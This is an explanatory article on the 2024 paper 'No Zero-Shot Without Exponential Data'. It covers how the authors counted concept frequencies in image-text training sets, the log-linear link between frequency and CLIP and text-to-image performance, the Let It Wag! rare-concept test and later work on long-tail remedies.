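# "No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data": the Tübingen and Oxford study of concept frequency in multimodal models

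## What did the paper ask, and how did its authors count concepts?

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, is a study of multimodal models, which here means AI models that handle both images and text. Its eight authors counted how often some 4,000 concepts appear in the data used to train such models, then compared each concept's count with how well the models perform on it. They found that performance rises by a roughly fixed amount each time the count is multiplied by a fixed factor. The result soon became part of a public argument about whether ever larger training sets would keep producing better models.

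Developers train these models in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of images and captions, mostly gathered from the web. CLIP, a type of model OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns at this stage to match images with their captions. It turns every image and every piece of text into a list of numbers, and training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The model can then sort pictures into categories that users choose after training. To find out whether a photograph shows a tench, a freshwater fish, a user supplies a list of category names and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. The same comparison works for retrieval, finding the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion instead generate a new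 picture from a written prompt.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers describe all these abilities as "zero-shot", but the meaning of the term has changed, as Udandarao and colleagues explained in slides for the NeurIPS conference. In papers of the late 2000s, zero-shot learning meant that the training and test classes did not overlap. A model might learn from labelled photographs of some animals and then recognise a different animal from a description alone. Researchers could enforce that rule because their training sets were small enough for them to know the contents. With CLIP, the term came to cover a weaker condition, that nobody has trained the model further on the task. The pretraining data may have included any number of tench images, and with hundreds of millions of captions from the web, usually nobody knew how many.

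A model that scores highly on recognising tench may have generalised to a concept it never saw in training, or it may have learned from thousands of captioned examples. Udandarao and colleagues asked which better describes current multimodal models by testing how performance on a concept depends on how often it appears in the pretraining data. This required counting every test concept in datasets of up to 400 million samples.

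### The authors and the paper's history

Vishaal Udandarao and Ameya Prabhu are equal first authors. Matthias Bethge, of the University of Tübingen, and Samuel Albanie, of the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, jointly supervised the work and were also Udandarao's doctoral supervisors. Prabhu worked at both Tübingen and Oxford. The other authors are Adhiraj Ghosh, Yash Sharma, and two Oxford researchers, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi.

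Torr leads the Torr Vision Group in Oxford's engineering department. The group began at Oxford Brookes University in 2005, moved to the University of Oxford in 2013, and has since expanded from computer vision into AI safety and AI for science. The Bethge Lab, a non-profit academic group at the Tübingen AI Center, currently studies how AI systems can keep learning after deployment.

The CLIP half of the work came out first, in a short paper by six of the eight authors, *Pre-training Concept Frequency is predictive of CLIP Zero-shot Performance*. A workshop on data problems at the ICLR 2024 conference published it on 4 March 2024, and Udandarao and colleagues presented it in Vienna on 11 May. The full version, which added Ghosh and Sharma as authors and covered text-to-image models too, had appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 4 April. The authors revised the full version in October, and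 it appeared in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### From a test set to a count

A "concept" in this study is a class name from a test set or a noun from a test set's captions or prompts. Udandarao and colleagues used 27 test sets: 17 for classification, 2 for retrieval and 8 for image generation. The class names include "tench" from ImageNet, a standard classification test with 1,000 classes, and activities such as "brushing teeth" and scenes such as "abbey" from other tests. Retrieval and generation tests have no classes, so the researchers used nouns instead. For example, "A man is wearing a hat" yields "man" and "hat". They dropped ambiguous or irrelevant concepts with fewer than five test samples, which left 4,029.

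They then built an index of the captions in each pretraining dataset, like the one at the back of a book. Language software picked out the nouns and reduced words to their base forms, so that "tenches" and "tench" share an entry. Each entry lists the samples whose captions contain the word. Looking up "tench" takes no longer in a dataset of 400 million captions than in one of 3 million. For a concept of several words, such as "lab coat", the authors looked up each word separately and kept only the samples listed under all of them.

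Images have no words to look up, so the authors used RAM++, a tagging model that takes a list of concepts with descriptions and estimates the probability that a given image contains each concept. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. The one for tench mentions a greenish or brownish body, reddish fins, small scales and a pair of barbels near the mouth. Such details help the tagger handle synonyms and relate broad terms to narrow ones. The authors had also tried CLIP itself and object detectors and found them weaker on fine-grained classes, but they support this with only a handful of example images and no error rates.

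An image counts as showing a tench if RAM++ gives a probability of 0.7 or more. The researchers also tried 0.5 and 0.6, but these thresholds let in more images that did not fit the concept. They preferred missing some real tench to counting false ones.

A sample enters the final count only if its image and its caption both match. In symbols, let *I(c)* be the set of samples whose image RAM++ tags with concept *c*, and *T(w)* the set of samples whose caption contains the word *w*. If the name of the concept consists of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, the concept frequency is

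*f(c)* = | *I(c)* ∩ *T(w*₁*)* ∩ … ∩ *T(w*ₖ*)* |

There is only one word for tench. A photograph of the fish with the caption "a tench from the canal" adds one to the count. The same photograph captioned "Saturday's catch" adds nothing, and neither does a picture of a pub called The Tench.

The counting method is simple but takes a lot of computing time. For the largest dataset, tagging the images took 2,070 hours on a single GPU machine, and building the caption index took 7,200 hours on a single server. The researchers released over 300 gigabytes of results so that others don't have to repeat the work.

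### The datasets and the models

The paper pairs four of its five main datasets with the CLIP models: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M, whose names give their approximate sizes in millions of samples. CC-3M's makers removed the names of people and places from its captions, so the only nouns left are common nouns. YFCC-15M consists of Flickr photographs with whatever the users wrote about them. LAION-400M takes images from a general web crawl and uses their alt text as captions. Alt text is the short description a website attaches to an image, and it is often just a placeholder. The fifth dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, comes from the same kind of crawl and is paired with the text-to-image models. It has about 161 million samples, judging by the paper's figures.

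The 34 models consist of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. The CLIP models are versions that other researchers trained on the four open datasets, with two kinds of image network (ResNet and Vision Transformer) in several sizes. They do not include OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is not public. The text-to-image models range from 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Many are variants of Stable Diffusion, and the rest include DALL·E Mini, GigaGAN and the DeepFloyd-IF family.

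The authors used counts from LAION-Aesthetics for all 24 models. Those counts must be an approximation for at least one model, minDALL-E, which the paper's bibliography lists as "minDALL-E on Conceptual Captions", the family that includes CC-3M and CC-12M. How much this matters depends on how similar the datasets are.

### Where the counts can go wrong

Requiring a match in both image and caption keeps out many false hits but also misses true ones. RAM++ may give a tench in murky water a probability of only 0.6. The index matches exact words, so if a caption calls the fish a "doctor fish", the sample is not counted even if the tagger recognised the animal. Long names are missed most often. One of the 4,029 concepts, from a test of car models, is "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", and few people who post a picture of that car will write all four words. A count of zero may therefore mean only that the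 method failed to find the concept, so Udandarao and colleagues left zero-count concepts out of their main plots.

Words with several meanings cause a different kind of error. "Watch", "bear", "fly" and "park" all appear in captions unrelated to the object in the test. The image check removes many of these samples, but not all. The authors found such words especially among concepts with more than 10,000 matches, along with broad terms like "dog", which covers every breed that ImageNet treats as a separate class. A large count for these concepts does not necessarily mean many examples of what the test images show.

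The method probably misses a larger share of samples for specialist names than for "cat" or "hat", so some concepts that look very rare may be only moderately rare. An even undercount would do little harm, because the later analysis uses the ratios between concept counts, and those would stay the same if the method missed half the samples of every concept.

### What the counts revealed about the data

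In every dataset, more than two thirds of the concepts occur at almost negligible rates relative to the dataset's size, while a small group is far more common, a pattern researchers call a long-tailed distribution. Part of the tail comes from the choice of concepts, since the test sets contain many bird species and aircraft variants that would be scarce in any collection of ordinary pictures. But in their slides, Udandarao and colleagues noted that the tail persists even in MetaCLIP and SynthCLIP, two datasets whose makers had deliberately balanced the concepts. They said this happens because one thing can appear under two names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", and because different things appear together, so adding pictures of woodpeckers also adds pictures of trees.

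Concepts that are rare in one dataset also tend to be rare in the others. Between pairs of the four CLIP datasets, the correlation in concept frequency ranges from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M). Udandarao and colleagues attributed this to the datasets' common source, the internet. If they are right, another web crawl would add few examples of the rare concepts.

The paper gives correlations of 0.96 for CC-3M with YFCC-15M, 0.97 for CC-12M with YFCC-15M, and only 0.79 for CC-3M with CC-12M. These figures cannot all be correct for a single list of concepts, because two datasets that both track a third so closely must correlate with each other at 0.84 or above. Perhaps each figure was calculated on a different subset, such as the concepts found in both datasets of the pair. The broad similarity probably still holds, but LAION-400M, the largest of the four datasets,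 resembles the others least.

Finally, the authors measured how often captions and images fail to correspond. They listed the concepts in each image and the concepts in its caption, and marked the pair as misaligned if the two lists had nothing in common. To check the result, they took 200 random pairs from each of the four CLIP datasets and judged by hand whether the caption was irrelevant to the image.

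| Dataset | No shared concept (automatic) | Irrelevant caption (by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |

YFCC-15M stands out because nobody filtered its text for quality, and Flickr users tend to write about the occasion rather than what the picture shows. LAION-400M does well because its makers used CLIP to filter out poorly matched pairs.

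The hand check agrees with the automatic figures about as closely as a sample of 200 pairs allows, since chance alone can shift a percentage by roughly four to seven points either way. But it checks only the overall figure for each dataset. The automatic method also marks a pair as misaligned when the tagger misses an object or the caption uses an unlisted synonym, and other errors can cancel these out in the total. A sample of 200 pairs will rarely contain even one tench, so it cannot show whether the count for tench, or for any other rare concept, is right.

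## How does performance depend on how often a concept appears?

The main result of Udandarao and colleagues is that average accuracy rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*f*)

Here *f* is the concept frequency, *a* is the accuracy the line gives for a single sample, and *b* is the gain in percentage points each time the frequency grows tenfold. Going from 10 to 100 samples therefore adds as much accuracy as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Gaining *d* more points requires 10^(*d*/*b*) times as many samples, which is the "exponential data" in the paper's title.

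### How the authors drew the lines

Because thousands of separate dots would be hard to read, "No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" divides the frequency axis into bins and plots the average performance of the concepts in each. It leaves out bins with very few concepts, using the interquartile range, a common rule for finding outliers by how far they lie from the middle half of the values. For each line, it reports a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and a t-test of whether chance could explain the correlation.

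Averaging makes a trend easier to see but hides how much concepts differ. If half the concepts in a bin score 90% and the other half 10%, the plot has a single point at 50%. So even when the bin averages correlate strongly, the count for tench may be a poor predictor of accuracy on tench.

The log-linear trend appears in all 16 of the paper's main plots. For classification, performance is the share of test images the model labels correctly. For retrieval, it is recall at 10, the share of searches in which the right item is among the first ten results. The retrieval trend also holds when only the first result or the first five count, whether the model is finding images from captions or captions from images.

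### A worked example

An appendix table gives average classification accuracy by frequency bin. The last column below is calculated from those averages by dividing the total rise in accuracy by the three tenfold steps in frequency.

| Training data and model | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 10.1 |
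| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.1 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 |

The ResNet-50 trained on CC-3M gains about 10 points for each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M starts much higher but gains only about 6 points per tenfold increase, so it needs about 49 times as many examples to gain 10 points.

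These multipliers are rough because the lines are not quite straight. For the ViT-L-14, the three steps grow from 3.6 to 5.2 to 9.0 points as concepts become more common. Ten more points would take about 13 times as many examples at the slope of the last step, but more than 600 times as many at the slope of the first.

Rows from different datasets also cover different concepts. A concept with five matches in CC-3M may have hundreds in LAION-400M, so the concepts left in LAION's lowest bin are much more obscure. Even so, a ViT-B-16 model scores 12% on the lowest bin when trained on CC-3M and 52% when trained on LAION-400M. The constant *a* therefore depends on a lot besides the number of examples of the concept.

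### Image generation

Images from text-to-image models can't be scored against a right answer, so Udandarao and colleagues had each model generate four images per prompt and rated them automatically. Their main plots use an aesthetics score, which predicts how attractive people would find an image. This score rises with log concept frequency across the models tested, though they describe the trend as slightly less pronounced than for CLIP. They attribute the difference to the high frequencies of the concepts in the prompts.

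This is weaker evidence than the classification results. An attractive picture of the wrong fish can get a high aesthetics score. The researchers also found a similar trend with CLIP scores, which use a CLIP model to measure how well a picture matches its prompt. But CLIP is worse at recognising rare concepts, so a low score may result from an error by CLIP rather than a bad picture.

Human ratings would avoid both problems. "No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" uses some from HEIM, an earlier benchmark of text-to-image models, and its main text describes the trends in these ratings as similar. Its appendix, however, describes the trends as inconsistent and gives this as the reason for the paper's own small human study.

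For that study, the researchers collected the names of 50,000 people from Wikidata and found about 10,000 of them in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics. They sampled 360 people, taking frequency into account, and prompted Stable Diffusion v1.4 for a "headshot of" each. Six volunteers compared the pictures with real photographs and rated each as accurate (1 point), somewhat accurate (0.5) or inaccurate (0). Each volunteer rated 72 pictures, and a tenth of the pictures went to three raters. Average accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the name appeared. The study is small and covers only faces from one model, but it does measure whether the picture shows the person named in the prompt.

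### The controls

"No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" repeats the CLIP analysis with three kinds of prompt: the bare class name, "A photo of a" followed by the name, and an average over 80 wordings. It also counts concepts from images alone and from captions alone, and tests four models trained with SLIP or CyCLIP, which add training objectives to CLIP's to improve generalisation. The log-linear trend appears in all of these tests.

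A common concept has more training images, so it probably has more that closely resemble the test images, and these near-copies might explain the whole trend. To check this, the researchers took LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million did much worse overall, but its accuracy still rose with log frequency. According to the appendix, they measured similarity only to ImageNet's validation images, so the control is strongest for ImageNet and less direct for the tests of birds, cars or aircraft.

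The second control changes the mix of concepts. Web datasets have similar mixes, so the trend could depend on something peculiar to the web. The authors therefore analysed a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions that two of them, Torr and Bibi, had helped create, and found the trend there too. This evidence is useful but not fully independent of the web, because the images came from generators trained on web data. If a generator draws rare concepts badly, a model trained on its images will also learn them badly.

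### Why accuracy sometimes dips for common concepts

In the classification plots for CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy falls slightly at the highest frequencies. The authors suggest that this happens because the most common concepts include ambiguous words, such as "watch", and broad terms, such as "dog". The 95% confidence intervals are also much wider at high frequencies than at moderate ones, so part of the fall may be noise.

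They present their explanation as a hypothesis, and it does not cover every case. Their list of very common concepts also includes "cucumber", "lipstick" and "lab coat", which are not especially ambiguous or broad.

### Does frequency "determine" performance?

The evidence directly shows that, after the same training run, a model does better on common concepts than on rare ones. The paper makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that concept frequency "determines" performance. To show that frequency is the cause, researchers would have to change how often a concept such as tench appears in the training data, keep everything else the same and train the model again, and none of the controls does this.

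The main worry is that rare concepts are often harder to recognize for reasons other than their rarity. The rarest ImageNet classes in web data are mostly narrow categories of living things, such as "barn spider" and "gyromitra", a kind of mushroom. A model has to tell a barn spider from several other spiders, while few classes look like a T-shirt. The tests also differ in difficulty. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, so random guessing gets 10% of images right, while CUB has 200 bird species, so guessing gets 0.5%. Models may do better on common concepts partly because those concepts appear in easier tests.

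This objection applies less to the study of public figures, because an obscure person's face is not obviously harder to draw than a famous person's.

In later work, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the training mix. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, they sorted training images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures, then drew fewer samples from large clusters and more from small ones than random sampling would. A cluster of *c* images gets a share of the training samples proportional to *c*^α, so α = 1 is ordinary random sampling and α = 0 gives every cluster the same share.

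In short runs of 106 million samples, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 33.8% to 39.2% on ImageNet and from 13.4% to 20.2% on Let It Wag!, Udandarao and colleagues' test of rare concepts. Setting α to 2, which favours large clusters, lowered Let It Wag! accuracy to 5.1%. The model and the number of samples seen were the same each time, so the change in the data mix must have caused the differences.

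That makes it very likely that frequency has a real effect. But the experiment does not measure the slope for a single concept, because clusters are not concepts and the extra samples from small clusters are repeats of the same images. Training on one tench photograph ten times probably helps a model less than training on ten different tench photographs.

Other results suggest that frequency is only one cause. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) describes a test in which an image generator had to draw pairs of common and rare concepts. The success rate was 33.3% after ordinary further training, 49.3% when rare concepts were given more weight according to their frequency, and 65.7% when the weights came from a measure calculated with the model itself. All three runs used the same images, so the training method made a large difference even though the concept counts were the same.

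*LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of language models on rare words, compares models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. When a rare word appeared equally often in both corpora, the models trained on the larger one handled it better, perhaps because they had learned more about the surrounding language. For CLIP, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that accuracy also depends on which concepts appear together in training. "Influences" would therefore have been a safer word than "determines" in the Tübingen and Oxford study's subtitle, "Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance".

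### Is CLIP unusually good with uneven data?

At the same conference, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported a seemingly opposite result in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* They counted the captions matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that the counts correlated only weakly with the accuracy of 41 public CLIP models on each class. The correlation was weaker than in supervised models, which learn from images with fixed class labels, and it weakened further as CLIP's training data grew.

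Their main explanation is the way CLIP trains. A supervised classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes at every step, while CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch. In one of the team's datasets, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, and the share is much smaller with web data, which covers far more concepts. When a batch includes an image of a rare class, many of the common classes are absent, which reduces the model's bias toward predicting them.

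Wen and colleagues tested this by giving a supervised classifier only a random subset of the classes at each step. The classifier's bias towards common classes fell to about that of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. A subset of around 100 classes worked best. More descriptive captions, more data and a wider range of concepts also made CLIP less sensitive to frequency.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team measured. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over bins of concepts with similar frequency, while Wen and colleagues correlated frequency with accuracy across individual classes. When Wen and colleagues also plotted averages, CLIP did worse on rare classes too, but with a very wide spread. In YFCC-15M, 29 ImageNet classes match fewer than ten captions, yet a CLIP model trained on that dataset gets at least half the test images right for 12 of them.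 For the six classes with a single matching caption, accuracy ranges from 0% to 82%. Some of these classes may have more examples than the caption matches indicate, but with such a wide range, frequency is a poor predictor of accuracy for any one rare class.

The choice of tests also matters. Wen and colleagues found stronger links between frequency and performance on birds, flowers and satellite images, all of which Udandarao and colleagues included. The two papers agree about scale, since the slopes calculated above are flatter for LAION-400M than for the smaller CC-3M. They differ on how much frequency matters. Wen and colleagues suspect that many of CLIP's remaining errors come from classes that are hard or badly defined, such as ImageNet's separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and that more data won't fix these errors.

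### Why a logarithm, and what does model size change?

Udandarao and colleagues do not offer a theory of the trend or establish how model size affects its slope. Most later work on both questions concerns language models, where similar patterns occur. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a linear relationship between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that OLMo, an open language model, recalls it. The relationship appears early in training and strengthens as training continues.

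One candidate explanation comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. As a stand-in for training frequency they used the number of published works on the topic. The quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

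Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. The formula is based on the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so they overlap and interfere. More examples make a concept's signal stronger, and more parameters reduce the interference.

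On this account, a straight line only approximates the middle of the curve, which has to flatten near 0 and 1. That is plausible for any score with a maximum. But Smith and colleagues say that the theory motivates the curve without proving it, and the LAION-400M figures do not fit it well. Above 50%, the steps should get smaller, but the ViT-L-14's get larger. Counting errors may partly explain this. If many concepts with a recorded count of five really have hundreds of examples, the left end of the line will look too flat.

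*Effective Frontiers* (2026) starts from the long-tailed distribution of patterns in data and derives how a model's total error falls with scale, but it does not derive the model's accuracy on each concept.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of model size more directly. In its simplified mathematical model, a network has room for a limited number of features and keeps the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task. Features of rare tasks rank last, so only wide networks have room for them. Small networks also lose the little they learn from each rare example, because updates for common tasks overwrite it.

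The team then trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. The researchers set how often each task appeared, so this was a controlled experiment on frequency, which the CLIP paper lacked.

Results from other groups also suggest that models differ most on rare material. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared language models of various designs and sizes trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on common facts but differed clearly on rare ones. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reports that larger models fit rare data better. If the same were true of CLIP, performance would rise less steeply with concept frequency in larger models.

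The accuracy table shows little sign of that. Moving from ViT-B-16 to ViT-L-14 on LAION-400M adds 6.8, 5.3, 6.3 and 5.9 points in the four bins, from rarest to most common, so the slope hardly changes. This compares only two sizes, about 150 million and 430 million parameters, and a wider range could give a different answer. The models also differ in more than size, because the larger one divides images into smaller patches.

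## How do models handle rare, absent and newly combined concepts?

If accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency, models should do badly on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with Let It Wag!, a set of images showing 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. Many are specific kinds of living things, such as the tropical kingbird and the Kentucky warbler. Others are aircraft, such as the A310, and a few are everyday things, including eggnog, ladles and letter openers.

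### How the authors built Let It Wag!

The researchers searched Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing for each concept and kept only images dated after January 2023, so that fewer would already be in the models' training data. Software then discarded the 5% of images least similar to the others and removed near-copies. The researchers checked the remaining images by hand, ran a second search for duplicates and cut every concept to 448 images, which left about 130,000 in total.

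The median frequency of the 290 concepts is 97.5, so half of them have fewer than 100 matches in a dataset of 400 million pairs. The mean is much higher, 1,096, because a few concepts are fairly common. "Partridge", for example, has 9,489 matches.

According to the appendix, the study excluded every concept with a count of zero, yet the same appendix lists three with that count: the red-necked grebe, the SR-20 aircraft and the globe-flower. It is hard to believe that there is no mention of a red-necked grebe in 400 million web captions. All three names contain a hyphen, so the caption index may have failed to match them.

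### Results for 40 CLIP models

All 40 CLIP models tested do worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet, although Let It Wag! has fewer classes. The best model, a ViT-H-14 with 986 million parameters, gets 71.91% on Let It Wag! and 83.44% on ImageNet. Its training data, DataComp-DFN, is a web dataset from which a filtering model had removed badly matched images and captions.

"No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" states that accuracy drops by up to 20 points, but its full table shows larger drops for 26 of the 40 models. The largest is 36.8 points, from 57.77% on ImageNet to 20.97% on Let It Wag!, for a ViT-B-16 trained on CommonPool, a collection from the DataComp project.

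As with the main trend, rarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Let It Wag! includes many similar-looking kinds of bird, snake and airliner.

Among the higher-capacity models, the fitted line has a slope of 1.58, so a model that scores one point higher on ImageNet tends to score about 1.58 points higher on Let It Wag!, and stronger models are closing the gap. The six models trained on LAION-2B follow the same pattern with the dataset held fixed. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rises by 13.5 points on ImageNet and 21.8 points on Let It Wag!. This gives some support to the idea that larger models learn more of the tail. But the best models already exceed 80% on ImageNet, where they have less room to improve, and this alone would make the slope steeper.

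### Generating pictures of rare concepts

The study also tested how three image generators draw the rare concepts. They often produced the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow" and something unrecognisable for "ocarina", a small wind instrument.

To measure this, the researchers took the 25 rarest concepts in the test and 25 frequent ones, with 100 real photographs of each. For each generated picture, an image-recognition network found the most similar photograph, and the picture passed if that photograph showed the right concept. Stable Diffusion XL's pass rate was 13 points lower on rare concepts than on frequent ones. The gap was 11 points for Stable Diffusion v2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal.

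"No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" reports only these differences, so Stable Diffusion XL may have the largest gap because it draws common things better rather than rare things worse. All three generators are also old by 2026 standards, and current ones may have quite different gaps.

### More data or better data?

The results table also makes it possible to compare training sets. The sizes below are approximate.

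| Training data | Image-text pairs | ViT-B-16, Let It Wag! | ViT-L-14, Let It Wag! | ViT-L-14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 39.13% | 46.59% | 72.74% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 44.21% | 51.03% | 75.25% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 400 million | 46.50% | 52.78% | 76.20% |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion | 52.89% | 63.04% | 79.21% |

LAION-2B has five times as much data as LAION-400M and scores 4.4 points higher with the ViT-L-14. DataComp, selected from a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, is smaller than LAION-2B but scores 12 points higher. MetaCLIP-400M, which limits how many samples each search term can contribute, also beats LAION-2B with a fifth of the data.

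Models can train on the same data many times, so a fair comparison must also account for the number of samples each one processed. Liang and colleagues report that the ViT-B-16 models trained on LAION-400M and MetaCLIP-400M each processed 12.8 billion samples, about 32 passes through equally large datasets. The 7-point difference between them therefore comes mostly from the choice of data. Udandarao and colleagues do not report this number for the LAION-2B and DataComp models, so that comparison is less well controlled.

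None of this contradicts the log-linear trend. "No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" did not count the rare concepts in LAION-2B or DataComp, and a well-chosen dataset may contain more usable examples of each.

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data still helps by training SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion samples, so those trained on smaller datasets went through them repeatedly. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised the largest model's ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%. Accuracy at identifying where in the world a household photograph was taken rose more, from 40.9% to 46.3%. Performance also improved on low-resource languages such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web.

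Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to rare cultural concepts that only a very large dataset covers well, but the evidence is mixed. The guessing test gives the model ten labelled examples per place, whereas on the three zero-shot tests of objects and landmarks from around the world, the same tenfold increase added only 0.1 to 1.3 points. The team also found that filtering with CLIP, which usually raises scores on standard tests, made the data less culturally diverse.

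### Remedies for the long tail

Some remedies improve how a trained model is used without changing the model itself. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, had a language model list synonyms for each class name and counted how often each appeared in the training captions. They then prompted CLIP with the most common synonym. For example, "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION-400M as "cash machine". These prompts outperformed hand-written ones across nine test sets, which means that CLIP had learned some apparently unknown concepts under another name.

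Their other method retrieves the same number of training images for each class, up to 500, and trains a small classifier on top of the unchanged CLIP model. It worked even better, but it requires knowing the classes in advance and having access to the training data.

Other researchers change the data before or during training. MetaCLIP balances its data by capping each of 500,000 search terms at 20,000 images. Parashar and colleagues explained that this kind of balancing has limited effect because more than half of the terms match fewer than 50 images, and a cap removes images for common terms without adding any for rare ones.

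Liang and colleagues' cluster sampling method, DynamiCS, also repeats samples of rare material. In their main runs on LAION-400M, a ViT-B-16 scored 42.1% on Let It Wag! with DynamiCS and 31.9% with random sampling, for the same number of samples. On a filtered DataComp set of 130 million pairs, the score rose from 35.5% to 46.5%. ImageNet accuracy rose by about 5 points in each case. On the filtered DataComp set, accuracy on bird species also rose, from 50.7% to 65.2%, but accuracy on car models fell from 83.7% to 74.7%, perhaps because the method cuts back the large clusters of car pictures in web data.

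With longer training, DynamiCS reached 52.0% on Let It Wag! after 299 GPU hours, while the standard LAION-400M model reached 39.1% after about 10,700 GPU hours. Some models in the original table score higher, including the ViT-B-16 models trained on DataComp (52.89%) and DataComp-DFN (56.59%). The ViT-H-14's 71.91% is still the highest score in any of these papers.

*Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, describes a method that balances each training batch instead of the whole dataset. The method draws 20,480 image-text pairs and keeps 4,096, favouring concepts that the batch still lacks. A ViT-B-32 trained this way scored 7.5% on Let It Wag!, against 5.1% with random batches and 5.3% with MetaCLIP-style balancing.

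The scores are low because these runs used only 128 million samples, a hundredth of a full CLIP run. At that scale, filtering improved the score more than balancing did. With random batches, keeping only the 30% of pairs whose captions best matched their images raised the score from 5.1% to 10.7%. Switching to balanced batches then raised it to 12.7%.

Concept balancing is also used in larger multimodal models, which combine an image network with a language model. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a training set of 85 million images chosen with weights that favour rare concepts.

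Rewriting captions has given less consistent results. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on LAION-400M with captions reworded by a language model scores 48.4% on Let It Wag!, 9 points more than with the original captions. But the model from *HQ-CLIP* (2025), whose captions come from a vision-language model, does better on ImageNet than a model trained on similar data without new captions (70.6% against 68.7%) and worse on Let It Wag! (38.2% against 42.4%). Perhaps the generated captions sometimes replace a rare name with a general description, such as "a small brown bird".

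### Concepts with a count of zero

In an appendix, Udandarao and colleagues also report average accuracy on the concepts with a count of zero.

| Training data and model | Count of 0 | Count of 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5% | 25.6% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% |

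"No Zero-Shot Without Exponential Data" describes accuracy on zero-count concepts as significantly lower than on the others. This is true for the smaller datasets, but the largest LAION-400M model does slightly better on concepts it has supposedly never seen than on those with up to ten examples.

The most likely reason is that the strict counting method missed many real examples, since most concepts from standard test sets probably appear somewhere in 400 million pairs. Judging by its accuracy on other rare concepts, the ViT-L-14 would also score about 60.4% on a concept with ten recorded examples.

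A concept with a count of zero in CC-3M is more often truly absent, since the dataset is over a hundred times smaller and its captions lack proper names. Accuracy of about 5% on these concepts suggests that models can rarely identify a concept whose name was missing from their training data, although the CC-3M models are weak in general.

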